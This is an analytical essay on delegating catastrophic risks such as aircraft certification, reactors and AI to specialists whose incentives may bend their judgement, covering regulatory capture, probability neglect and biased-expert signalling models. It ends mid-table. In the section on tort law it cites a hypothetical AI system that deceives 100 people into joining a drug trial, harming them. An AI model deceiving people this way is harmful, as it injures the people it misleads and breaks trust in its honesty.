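# When Experts' Interests Diverge from the Public's: Delegating Catastrophic Risk to Specialists

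## What delegating a catastrophic risk means, and why it is hard to check

A society delegates a catastrophic risk when it leaves a small group of specialists to judge how likely a disaster is and whether the precautions against it are good enough. Modern states do this with nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, airliners and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the people a disaster would harm take no part in the judgement and could not check it. The specialists' money, careers or reputations may also depend on the answer they give.

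A passenger who boards a newly built Boeing 737 MAX relies on a delegation of this kind. Before the aircraft can carry anyone, it needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Since 20 July 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has again let a unit inside Boeing issue the certificates for every 737 MAX and 787 the company builds (FAA, 2026). The unit's members work for Boeing and represent the FAA. The agency had withdrawn this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. It returned the authority gradually. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, and over eight months the agency found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates.

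Delegation of this kind in aviation dates to the 1940s, when the FAA's predecessor began appointing private designees, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). As the aircraft industry outgrew the government's staff in the 1950s, the government began to delegate certification work on small airplanes, engines and propellers to whole companies, partly to draw on the manufacturers' knowledge of their own products. Today, teams of government engineers and inspectors oversee the companies that hold this authority, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. But an agency that delegates because it lacks the people or the knowledge to do the work itself will, for the same reason, find it hard to tell whether someone else has done it well.

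### The basic terms

Economists call the party who does a task the *agent* and the party it is done for the *principal*. The passenger is a principal, and the engineer who signs the certificate is an agent. In practice the two are usually linked by a chain, in which voters elect a legislature, the legislature empowers an agency, and the agency authorises a unit in a company. The people in that unit answer to the agency for safety, but the company pays their salaries.

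*Information asymmetry* means that the agent knows things about the risk, or about its own effort, that the principal cannot see. AI developers, for example, know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Some of the secrecy has legitimate grounds, such as security and the protection of intellectual property. The report also describes gaps in knowledge that developers share with everyone else. Researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, and nobody can yet give robust, numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Even a regulator with full access to a company's records would therefore face considerable uncertainty.

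A *credence good* is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The standard example is car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part or only an adjustment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with surgeons operating more freely on patients who cannot second-guess them, but doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that either the customer can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable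 for doing too little.

Protection against disaster is a credence good that is especially hard to check. The main worry is what these economists call undertreatment, meaning too little of the service. A driver discovers undertreatment when the car fails to start, but a town beside a chemical plant may not discover it for years, because a year with poor safeguards usually looks the same as a year with good ones.

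The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a *conflict of interest* as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. A physician who owns shares in the maker of a drug she prescribes has a conflict of interest even if she always prescribes it appropriately, because the term describes her situation and implies nothing about her character. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Policies focus on money chiefly because it is easier to measure and regulate.

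People with a conflict of interest often say that others should judge their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies respond that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who are competent to judge it may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. They were writing about medicine, but the point applies more strongly to a reactor.

*Capture* happens when a regulator or adviser comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An aviation agency would be captured if it relaxed a rule to help a manufacturer meet its delivery dates, against its own view of the safety case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation that industry groups have more resources than the diffuse public and more at stake in any particular rule. Fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated wealth make capture more likely,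 and the AI industry has all of these. Some writers apply the word too loosely. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), for instance, raises the problem of capture over a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the category of high-risk AI narrowly. The white paper was lobbying, and it would be evidence of capture only if the regulators gave way for the company's sake and at the public's expense.

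### Three ways delegation can fail

Suppose the specialists at a power plant advise keeping it running, but the neighbours would object if they knew everything. The advice could have gone wrong in any of three ways.

- **The specialists are mistaken.** They have overlooked a way in which the plant can fail, and they would change their advice if someone pointed it out.
- **They are honest but want something different.** They put the chance of a major accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, say so openly, and think this a fair price for the electricity. The people who live downwind do not.
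- **They shade what they report.** They believe the chance is 1 in 1,000 and write 1 in 10,000, or they leave out the test that went badly.

The distinction matters because these problems need very different remedies. When specialists are mistaken, the remedy is more research and second opinions from people with different training. When they want something different from what the public wants, research won't help, and someone else has to set the acceptable level of risk. When they shade what they report, the remedy is checkers who can see the raw evidence and who lose nothing by reporting it. Economists have formal models of this last problem, in which an adviser who prefers one outcome chooses how much to reveal.

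Research on public trust makes much the same division. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, notes that scholars tend to group the qualities that make somebody trustworthy under ability, benevolence and integrity. An expert who lacks ability makes mistakes, one who lacks benevolence pursues other ends, and one who lacks integrity misreports. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people about all three. Some 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists are honest and 56% that most care about people's well-being. Most of the rest chose the midpoint of the scale, with only 11% expressing distrust of scientists' honesty and 15% of their concern for others. The survey asked about scientists in general, who mostly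 have no stake in a hazardous technology, so it cannot show how people regard those who do.

Still, the argument over delegation fits the pattern. Most of it is about whether specialists want what the public wants, and whether they report what they believe. Hardly anyone disputes that nuclear engineers understand reactors better than their neighbours do.

Outsiders find it hard to tell these failures apart, because a risk estimate that is too low looks the same whatever produced it. The specialist may struggle to as well. The National Academies cite social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence a decision, and that the person may not be aware of the influence. A specialist influenced this way sincerely believes an estimate that is wrong in the direction that benefits them. Whether to call this error or shading is partly a matter of taste, but sincerity clearly doesn't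 rule out bias.

### Why the usual checks are weak

Patients cannot judge surgeons either, but surgery works tolerably well because hospitals count deaths, injured patients sue, and employers dismiss incompetent surgeons. These checks depend on failures that are fairly common, leave someone able to pay damages, and leave time to improve. They work less well for catastrophes, which are rare, harm mainly outsiders, and are sometimes irreversible.

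When disasters are rare, a clean track record is weak evidence of safety. If a plant has the same chance *p* of disaster every year, independently of other years, the probability of thirty years without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is 0.74 if the true risk is 1 in 100 a year, and 0.997 if it is 1 in 10,000. Thirty quiet years are therefore likely in either case, and only about 1.35 times (0.997/0.74) as likely at the lower risk as at the higher. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would end up about 57% confident in the lower one, even though the expected loss is a hundred times greater at the higher one.

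The same conclusion follows from a rule of thumb in medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a procedure with no recorded complications can still carry a risk of them. After *n* trials without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 1 in 10. Ruling out yearly risks above 1 in 100 would take about 300 such years, and above 1 in 10,000 about 30,000.

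Experience accumulates faster where there are many similar installations. The table gives the probability of a record with no failures for a single plant and for a hundred plants with the same design and yearly risk, assuming they fail independently.

| True yearly risk per plant | One plant, 30 years | 100 plants, 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.04 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.74 | practically zero |
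| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.74 |

This is why a long safety record is informative in aviation, where thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and much less informative for a new type of reactor or an AI system unlike its predecessors. It is least informative for a disaster that would strike everyone at once, because there is only one world to observe. Specialists can also learn from lesser events, such as failed components and near misses. The FAA's comparison of alternating weeks used production defects, which, unlike crashes, are common enough to count over eight months. But estimating the chance of a disaster from defects requires a theory of how defects lead to disasters, and that theory generally comes from the specialists.

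Lawsuits are a weak check because the loss can exceed everything the responsible party owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses the legal term "judgment proof" for a party that cannot pay the full damages it owes. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company's liability effectively stops at what it can pay, so victims absorb the rest and the company has no financial reason to guard against those further losses. The law can also cap liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the limit, which left losses beyond it to society.

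Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that after a sufficiently bad catastrophe there may be no working courts to sue in. His remedy is to make companies pay for near misses, so that the penalty comes while somebody can still pay it. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and causes each of them $100,000 in harm. If a jury found that deploying the system had also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and each plaintiff could collect a further $20 million in punitive damages. Weil concedes that the remedy fails if near misses are unlikely to come first, and that current doctrine generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The jury would also have to rely on experts to estimate the catastrophic risk.

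The threat of dismissal is no better as a safeguard. If the true risk of disaster is 1 in 100 a year, about three in four specialists would complete a thirty-year career without seeing one, and the careless would retire with the same record as the careful. Employers see the costs of caution every quarter but hardly ever see the harm it prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. If a disaster does happen and the harm is irreversible, dismissing the person responsible cannot undo it.

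There are three broad positions on what to do about this.

- Specialists should decide, because they alone understand the hazard well enough, and interference from outsiders would add more error than it removed.
- Specialists' incentives bend their judgement, so their assurances need checking by people with nothing to gain, however sincere they are.
- The acceptable level of risk is for the public to settle, because it is a question of what people value, on which specialists have no special authority even when they are accurate and honest.

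A person can hold more than one of these about different parts of a decision. They part on questions that are, at least to some extent, open to evidence:

- Does payment by the party under review change what experts report, and by how much?
- In past disasters, did the specialists misjudge the danger, or did some of them see it and lose the argument?
- Can scientists fairly judge the danger of research on which their own careers depend?
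- Do experts and the public want different things, or do they want the same things and believe different facts?
- How strongly do pay, shares and career prospects tie AI safety researchers to the companies whose systems they assess?
- Can an outside evaluator get close enough to a company to be well informed and still remain independent of it?
- Which procedures get a dissenter's warning heard in time?

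## The case for leaving catastrophic risks to specialists

Most people who would leave catastrophic risks to specialists expect elected politicians to choose the goals, and specialists to judge which hazards are serious and which precautions work. Few want specialists to govern, and most would reject the label *guardianship*, the political scientist Robert Dahl's term for rule by a qualified minority.

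The simplest argument for delegation is that specialists know more. Neither legislators nor voters can learn enough engineering from a committee hearing to judge the design of a reactor's emergency cooling system. Defenders add that laypeople focus on vivid risks rather than probable ones, so politicians who answer to them will overspend on frightening hazards and neglect dull ones. Some relevant facts are also dangerous to publish. A public inquiry into whether a power station could survive an attack would have to describe the attacks it could not survive, and information about pathogens and the testing of AI systems raises similar worries. Finally, precautions against rare disasters have to last for decades, and a body insulated from elections can maintain them after voters lose interest.

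The need for secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it doesn't require that only the people who did the work check it, because a government can give security clearances to a second team. The judge Stephen Breyer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have been prominent American advocates of the other arguments.

### Breyer's corps of risk administrators

Breyer published *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) when he was a federal appeals judge, a year before he joined the Supreme Court. He argued that American regulation of health risks was erratic, and he blamed the system rather than the regulators, whom he thought intelligent and well-meaning. Zubler (1994) reviews the book and sets out the three faults Breyer found.

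One fault was tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its mission beyond what is sensible. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, it cost an extra $9.3 million to make the soil clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp where no children played, and everyone involved agreed that over half of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 anyway. A second fault was that agencies chose which risks to address largely in response to publicity. The third was inconsistency. An aviation rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion per life saved. Agencies also ignored risks that their own rules created. One set of sewage rules would save a life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged cities to burn the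 waste.

Breyer's full table of costs includes 21 rules above $10 million per life and one at $5.7 trillion, according to an article from the D.C. Bar. A critic cited in the article objected that the table includes rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the courts had rejected, adjusts costs and risks somewhat arbitrarily, and obscures the value judgements involved in discounting the cost of lives. The most extreme figures therefore deserve little weight. But the article also reports wide agreement that many assumptions behind risk regulation are inconsistent and arbitrary, and Breyer's argument depends mainly on that point.

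The "vicious circle" of the title runs between the public, Congress and the agencies. People misjudge risks, Congress responds with strict but inconsistent laws, and the agencies have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions that look arbitrary. Public confidence falls, and the pressure for strict laws grows. Breyer doubted that anyone could educate the public out of this or reform Congress, so he proposed to change the agencies. A small central group of civil servants, who had built their careers across several agencies, would set priorities for the whole government. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Risk Assessment* (1994), a hostile account in an environmental newsletter, lists the five features he wanted:

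- a mission to build a coherent system of risk regulation
- jurisdiction across agencies, so that it could move money from, say, toxic waste to vaccination
- a degree of insulation from political pressure
- enough prestige to attract capable staff
- the authority to get results

His precedents included France's Conseil d'État, an elite body that reviews the lawfulness of government actions, and the American armed forces.

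At Breyer's confirmation hearings in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called this kind of thinking "presumptuous and elitist". The Roanoke Times' *Breyer's Wisdom, Biden's Nonsense* (1994) reported that Breyer had complained of money spent on saving lives that might not even exist while women died of breast cancer for want of a mammogram. Biden explained his objection in his opening statement, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearings (1995), saying that it makes no purely economic sense to spend so much on the lives of people over 80, but Americans do so because they value the elderly. This is a good objection to a corps that would move money away from the old, but it doesn't justify the New Hampshire cleanup, which benefited hardly anyone. Breyer answered that a single group with published criteria would reduce many scattered decisions to a few policy choices, which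 Congress and the public could follow more easily.

Peter Montague, who wrote the newsletter's account, raised the harder problem that choosing between scientifically plausible risk models is partly a political judgement, whoever makes it. Breyer himself acknowledged that two such models for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on peanuts and grain, could differ by a factor of 40,000. Montague added that the armed forces and private industry had created most of the country's chemical hazards with excellent technical advice and almost complete insulation from politics.

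Breyer's evidence also comes mostly from small risks that regulators treat too aggressively, and his method is much less reliable for catastrophes. Suppose a $1 billion precaution guards against a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. If it lowers the chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000 a year for thirty years, it saves 300 lives on average, at $3.3 million each. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million a year, it saves three, at $333 million each. By the standards of Breyer's table, the precaution would be a bargain in the first case and an extravagance in the second, but thirty years without a disaster would hardly help anyone tell which estimate was right.

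### Sunstein on probability neglect

Breyer largely assumed that the public misjudges risk. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, tried to explain why. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He relied on two experiments that asked people how much they would pay to avoid something unpleasant. In the first, by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the threat was either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. In the second, Sunstein asked 83 law students, some of whom read a gruesome description of the cancer, what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water.

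| Threat | Lower and higher probability | Payment at lower | Payment at higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | 1% and 99% | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | 1% and 99% | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |
| Cancer, plain description | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, gruesome description | 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |

The payments are medians in the first experiment and means in the second, and all were hypothetical. The shock result is striking, but the arsenic result is weaker. The difference between the plain and gruesome descriptions was not statistically significant, and even students who read the plain one offered far less than ten times as much to remove ten times the risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later reported that payments to remove a vividly described cancer risk did not vary with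 a tenfold change in its size.

People can also worry too little about a risk. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt if the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, that adds up to more than 1 in 100. Sunstein therefore wants government to correct both "hysteria and neglect". For catastrophes, neglect is probably the greater danger, since there is no news footage of a disaster that has never happened.

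His remedy is to give specialists a large role, including something like peer review of proposed legislation, and to let Congress delegate policy to officials partly insulated from public alarm. But he rejects pure technocracy. "Democratic governments should respond to people's reflective values, not to their blunders," he writes, and he accepts that a society's values may justify overruling specialists even when they have the facts right. A society might, for instance, give extra weight to risks that fall mainly on the poor. He also counts fear as a harm in itself, so if education fails to calm people, a cheap measure that reassures them may be worth taking even when the danger is tiny.

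Sunstein concedes that spending heavily against a very improbable event may be worthwhile when the event would be a large-scale catastrophe. He also concedes that when nobody can assign probabilities at all, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In that case, someone who focuses on the worst outcome is not neglecting anything the specialists know. His argument is strongest for hazards whose probability is low and well known, such as shark attacks, but many of the hazards in the present debate are not like that.

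### Values or blunders?

Sunstein extended his case in a book, *Laws of Fear*. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) attacked the book's picture of the public in *Fear of Democracy*. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should be organised, a tendency they call *cultural cognition*. People who resent regulation will tend to find the evidence for a hazard weak, while those who distrust big business will tend to find it convincing. This would explain why experts disagree and why the public splits into camps over guns or nuclear power. Shared mental shortcuts alone would not explain those splits, because they should lead most people to err in the same direction.

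On this view, lay people's fears reflect values as well as errors, and expert cost-benefit analysis removes both. Kahan and his co-authors suggested that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because technical language keeps a divisive cultural fight out of the law.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a failure of reasoning. He said officials must respect people's values, but democracy does not oblige them to respect factual mistakes. Someone whose dislike of a company leads her to think the dam it built is about to burst is still wrong if the dam is sound. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's.

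Part of this dispute could be tested. If polarisation came from quick, intuitive thinking, people who reason more carefully should agree more with each other and with the experts. Kahan described a decade of research on the question in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). The people who scored highest on measures of careful reasoning were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

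That counts against Sunstein's explanation, at least on issues that have become part of people's political identity. It weakens his conclusion less, because a belief that someone defends skilfully out of loyalty may still be false. The more awkward implication is that careful reasoning may not protect specialists from their worldviews either. Delegating a polarised issue may then replace the public's values with the specialists' while appearing to remove values altogether.

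### The central-bank analogy

Central banks are the standard example of an insulated body keeping a commitment that politicians would break. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the underlying problem in 1977, with flood defences as one example. A government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect houses there. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice.

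Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, society's loss is ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *b* is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which briefly raises employment. Once people have signed wage contracts, πᵉ is fixed, and the government does best by choosing π = *b*. But people anticipate this, so πᵉ also equals *b*. Inflation then surprises no one, and society suffers a loss of ½*b*² that a binding promise of zero inflation would have avoided. One way to reduce this loss is to hand the decision to a central banker who cares less than the government does about the short-term gain.

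Politicians are similarly tempted to cut precautions against disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 a year, a government that does so has a 96% chance of completing a four-year term without one, and it can spend the savings immediately. An agency with secure funding and long appointments would be better placed to resist this temptation.

The comparison with central banks is weaker when it comes to checking the agency's work. In Britain the government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why. The public can leave interest rates to the Bank and still see how well it is doing. The risk of a catastrophe that has not happened can't be checked in this way. Parliament could set a target for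 reactors too, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a major release of radiation, but the specialists themselves would estimate whether a reactor met it. Insulating the agency would then protect it just as well if it were careless.

The two cases also differ in who receives the power. The economic argument is for giving power to a banker known to dislike inflation more than the government does. The equivalent for a hazardous technology would be a regulator more cautious than the politicians, but expertise alone does not make anyone cautious.

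### Where the case is strongest

Delegation is easiest to defend when failures are frequent enough to measure, nearly everyone agrees on the goal, and the profession punishes error. Routine commercial aviation nearly meets all three conditions.

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in every 5.8 million. If the underlying risk doubled, there would be about fourteen fatal accidents in an average year. At the old rate, the chance of that many or more in a year would be only about 1%. Outsiders who know nothing about aircraft would therefore probably notice the change within a year or two. They could also use data on non-fatal accidents, which are several times as common.

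Air safety is also an unusually uncontroversial goal. Passengers, airlines and manufacturers all lose from a crash, and pilots can die in one. People may disagree about how much to add to fares for a little more safety, but few would object to a cabin fire rule that saves lives at a cost of $100,000 each.

Pilots and mechanics who violate professional norms can lose their licences, and government investigators publish the causes of crashes. But since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have received limited protection from penalties. Punishing concealment more severely than error has proved useful in aviation because regulators learn more that way.

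All this supports delegating the safety of aircraft that have been flying for years, but it is much weaker support for doing the same with a new design. At the 2024 rate, the first half-million flights of a new model would produce 0.09 fatal accidents on average, and a model ten times as dangerous would still have about a 42% chance of completing those flights without a fatal accident. During that period passengers depend on the certifiers' analysis, much as people living near a new kind of reactor do.

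## The case that specialists' incentives bend their judgement

The engineers who analyse a new aircraft or reactor have employers, colleagues and careers, and the outsiders who depend on their analysis usually can't tell whether these have influenced it. Wagner (2019), discussing a book on expert failure, calls this a conundrum, because modern societies need experts but leave them free to use their knowledge for their own benefit. Political scientists and economists first made this argument about regulators, the specialists the public appoints to watch other specialists.

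### How industries win over their regulators

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, but that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that as the commission aged it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) traces much of the early scholarship on regulatory capture to this letter.

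The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned Olney's prediction into a theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that agencies have a life cycle. A long campaign creates the agency, which starts with zeal but little experience. The campaigners then move on. The agency still needs allies to defend its budget and powers, and the only people who follow its work closely are the ones it regulates. By old age it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements. Meier and Plumlee wrote in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978) that Bernstein's theory had dominated discussion of regulatory problems for two decades. In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), Martimort built a formal model in which capture develops through repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. Capture plausibly takes time because no court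 will enforce an exchange of favours, so each side has to learn that it can trust the other to return one.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit from the start. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 a person, too little to make studying oil policy worth anyone's time. The quota was worth about $2.5 billion to the oil industry, which therefore had a strong reason to defend it. A politician who opposed the quota would have angered the industry and gained very few votes. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little.

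Stigler added that industries often prefer a rule to a cash subsidy, because a rule can hold competitors back, while newcomers would claim a share of the cash. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than this example. He found that states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroad journeys were short and trucks competed most with railroads. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, reply that railroad journeys are also longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A legislature that cared only about the public might therefore have set the same limits. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United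 States had deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental rules that industry opposed. Weingast (1978) compared the theories with the budgets Congress gave several agencies. He tentatively rejected both the life cycle and the idea that industries design agencies as cartels, because groups other than producers clearly influenced the budgets.

Stigler was mainly worried about rules that keep prices high. For catastrophic risks, the greater worry is what Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*, in which firms get a rule or its enforcement weakened to save themselves money. Stigler's logic applies even more strongly here, because the public can't see a slightly higher chance of a meltdown the way Americans could see the price of petrol.

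### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too readily. If neighbours hear a son arguing with his father a few days before someone murders the father, they write, the police have a suspect but no grounds for a conviction. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute
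- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Olney's letter fails this test because it records what one lawyer expected, not what the commission did. Showing that an industry profits from a rule isn't enough either, since almost every rule makes somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline in the three decades after 1938. Even there, they find proof of the industry's role elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their standard exceptionally demanding. The standard is especially hard to meet for catastrophic risks, because people disagree about how much risk serves the public interest.

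Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *weak capture*, where the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, from *strong capture*, where the public would do better to abolish the regulator or start again. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that a nuclear regulator leans towards the industry is usually a reason to repair it rather than abolish it.

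### Capture without bribes

Many regulators who lean towards an industry have taken no money and believe they are serving the public. Kwak (2014) tries to explain how this happens in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business, and not with California's. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

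Kwak accepts that the regulator had a respectable argument, since a single set of rules might make credit cheaper, but he seeks to explain why regulators so often settled debatable questions in the banks' favour over two decades. He suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In 2010, a regulator of a large financial institution told one of its executives, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for a member of a visiting team from the new consumer protection agency.

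The laboratory evidence for these influences is solid but comes from artificial settings. In one experiment, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the label was effectively random. Kwak concedes that outsiders can rarely prove that such an influence decided a policy. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. The conditions he describes are probably at least as common in hazardous technologies as in banking, because reactor designers and reactor inspectors often train in the same departments, and few other people can follow their technical discussions.

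Regulators may also hope to work for the firms they oversee. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer offering regulators future jobs to bribing them. Hiring is public, so serving officials learn from each appointment that the firm rewards leniency. In their model, allowing or forbidding such a move based on what the official reported is usually more efficient than banning all such moves.

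The economist Roger Koppl extends the suspicion to experts in general. He defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, according to CEI's *Best Books of 2019*. *Expert Failure* (Koppl, 2018) argues that experts are ordinary people who become unreliable when they have a monopoly. They often get one from licensing rules or from government posts that shield them from competition and from the consequences of their decisions. Stigler had already studied how physicians, architects and other occupations use licensing to keep out competitors. Koppl is more concerned with the effect on what the public hears. For example, if only one body may assess a reactor, nobody else is in a position to expose its mistakes.

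### What a biased expert can credibly say

Even if the public knows that its expert prefers laxer precautions than it does, it can still learn something from the expert's advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the expert knows the facts and faces no direct penalty for misreporting them, and the listener cannot verify what the expert says.

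Suppose the danger of a technology, *r*, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The public chooses how strict the precautions will be and wants strictness equal to *r*. The expert wants *r* − *b*, where *b* measures the expert's bias towards laxity. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wants.

The expert can't credibly announce an exact figure. If the public believed every number, an expert with *b* = 0.1 who found a danger of 0.6 would announce 0.5. The public would learn to add 0.1, the expert would understate the danger further, and the announcements would soon convey no information. A vaguer report can be credible, but with *b* = 0.1 it can convey at most whether *r* is above or below 0.7.

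If the expert reports that the danger is below 0.7, the public chooses a strictness of 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7. If the expert reports that it is above 0.7, the public chooses 0.85. An expert who finds a danger of exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both policies, and so is indifferent between the two reports. At any lower danger the expert prefers 0.35, and at any higher danger 0.85, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. With a cutoff of 0.5, the expert would sometimes misreport. The two policies would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an expert who found a danger of 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, and so would report that the danger was below 0.5.

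In general, the cutoff *c* must satisfy *c* − *b* = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ + 2*b*. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so the expert would offer reassurance whatever the danger and the public would learn nothing from it.

A warning from this expert is more informative than a reassurance, because the expert warns only when the danger is so high that even they would find the lax policy too lax. A warning narrows the range of possible danger levels to 0.7 to 1, while a reassurance narrows it only to 0 to 0.7. Similarly, a patient learns more from a surgeon who advises against an operation than from one who recommends it.

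The pattern can reverse if experts choose what to investigate. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models experts who find it costly to gather information and always pass on everything they learn. Such an expert can be more precise when recommending the option they already preferred. Any bias affects which questions they study, so an auditor who checked only whether their reports were honest would miss it.

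Whether the public should take the decision away from a biased expert is a separate question. For the Crawford-Sobel example, the table compares the error when the public decides after hearing the expert's advice with the error when the expert decides. The error is the typical distance (the root mean square) between the policy and what the public wants.

| Bias *b* | Levels of danger the expert can convey | Error if the public decides on advice | Error if the expert decides |
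|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

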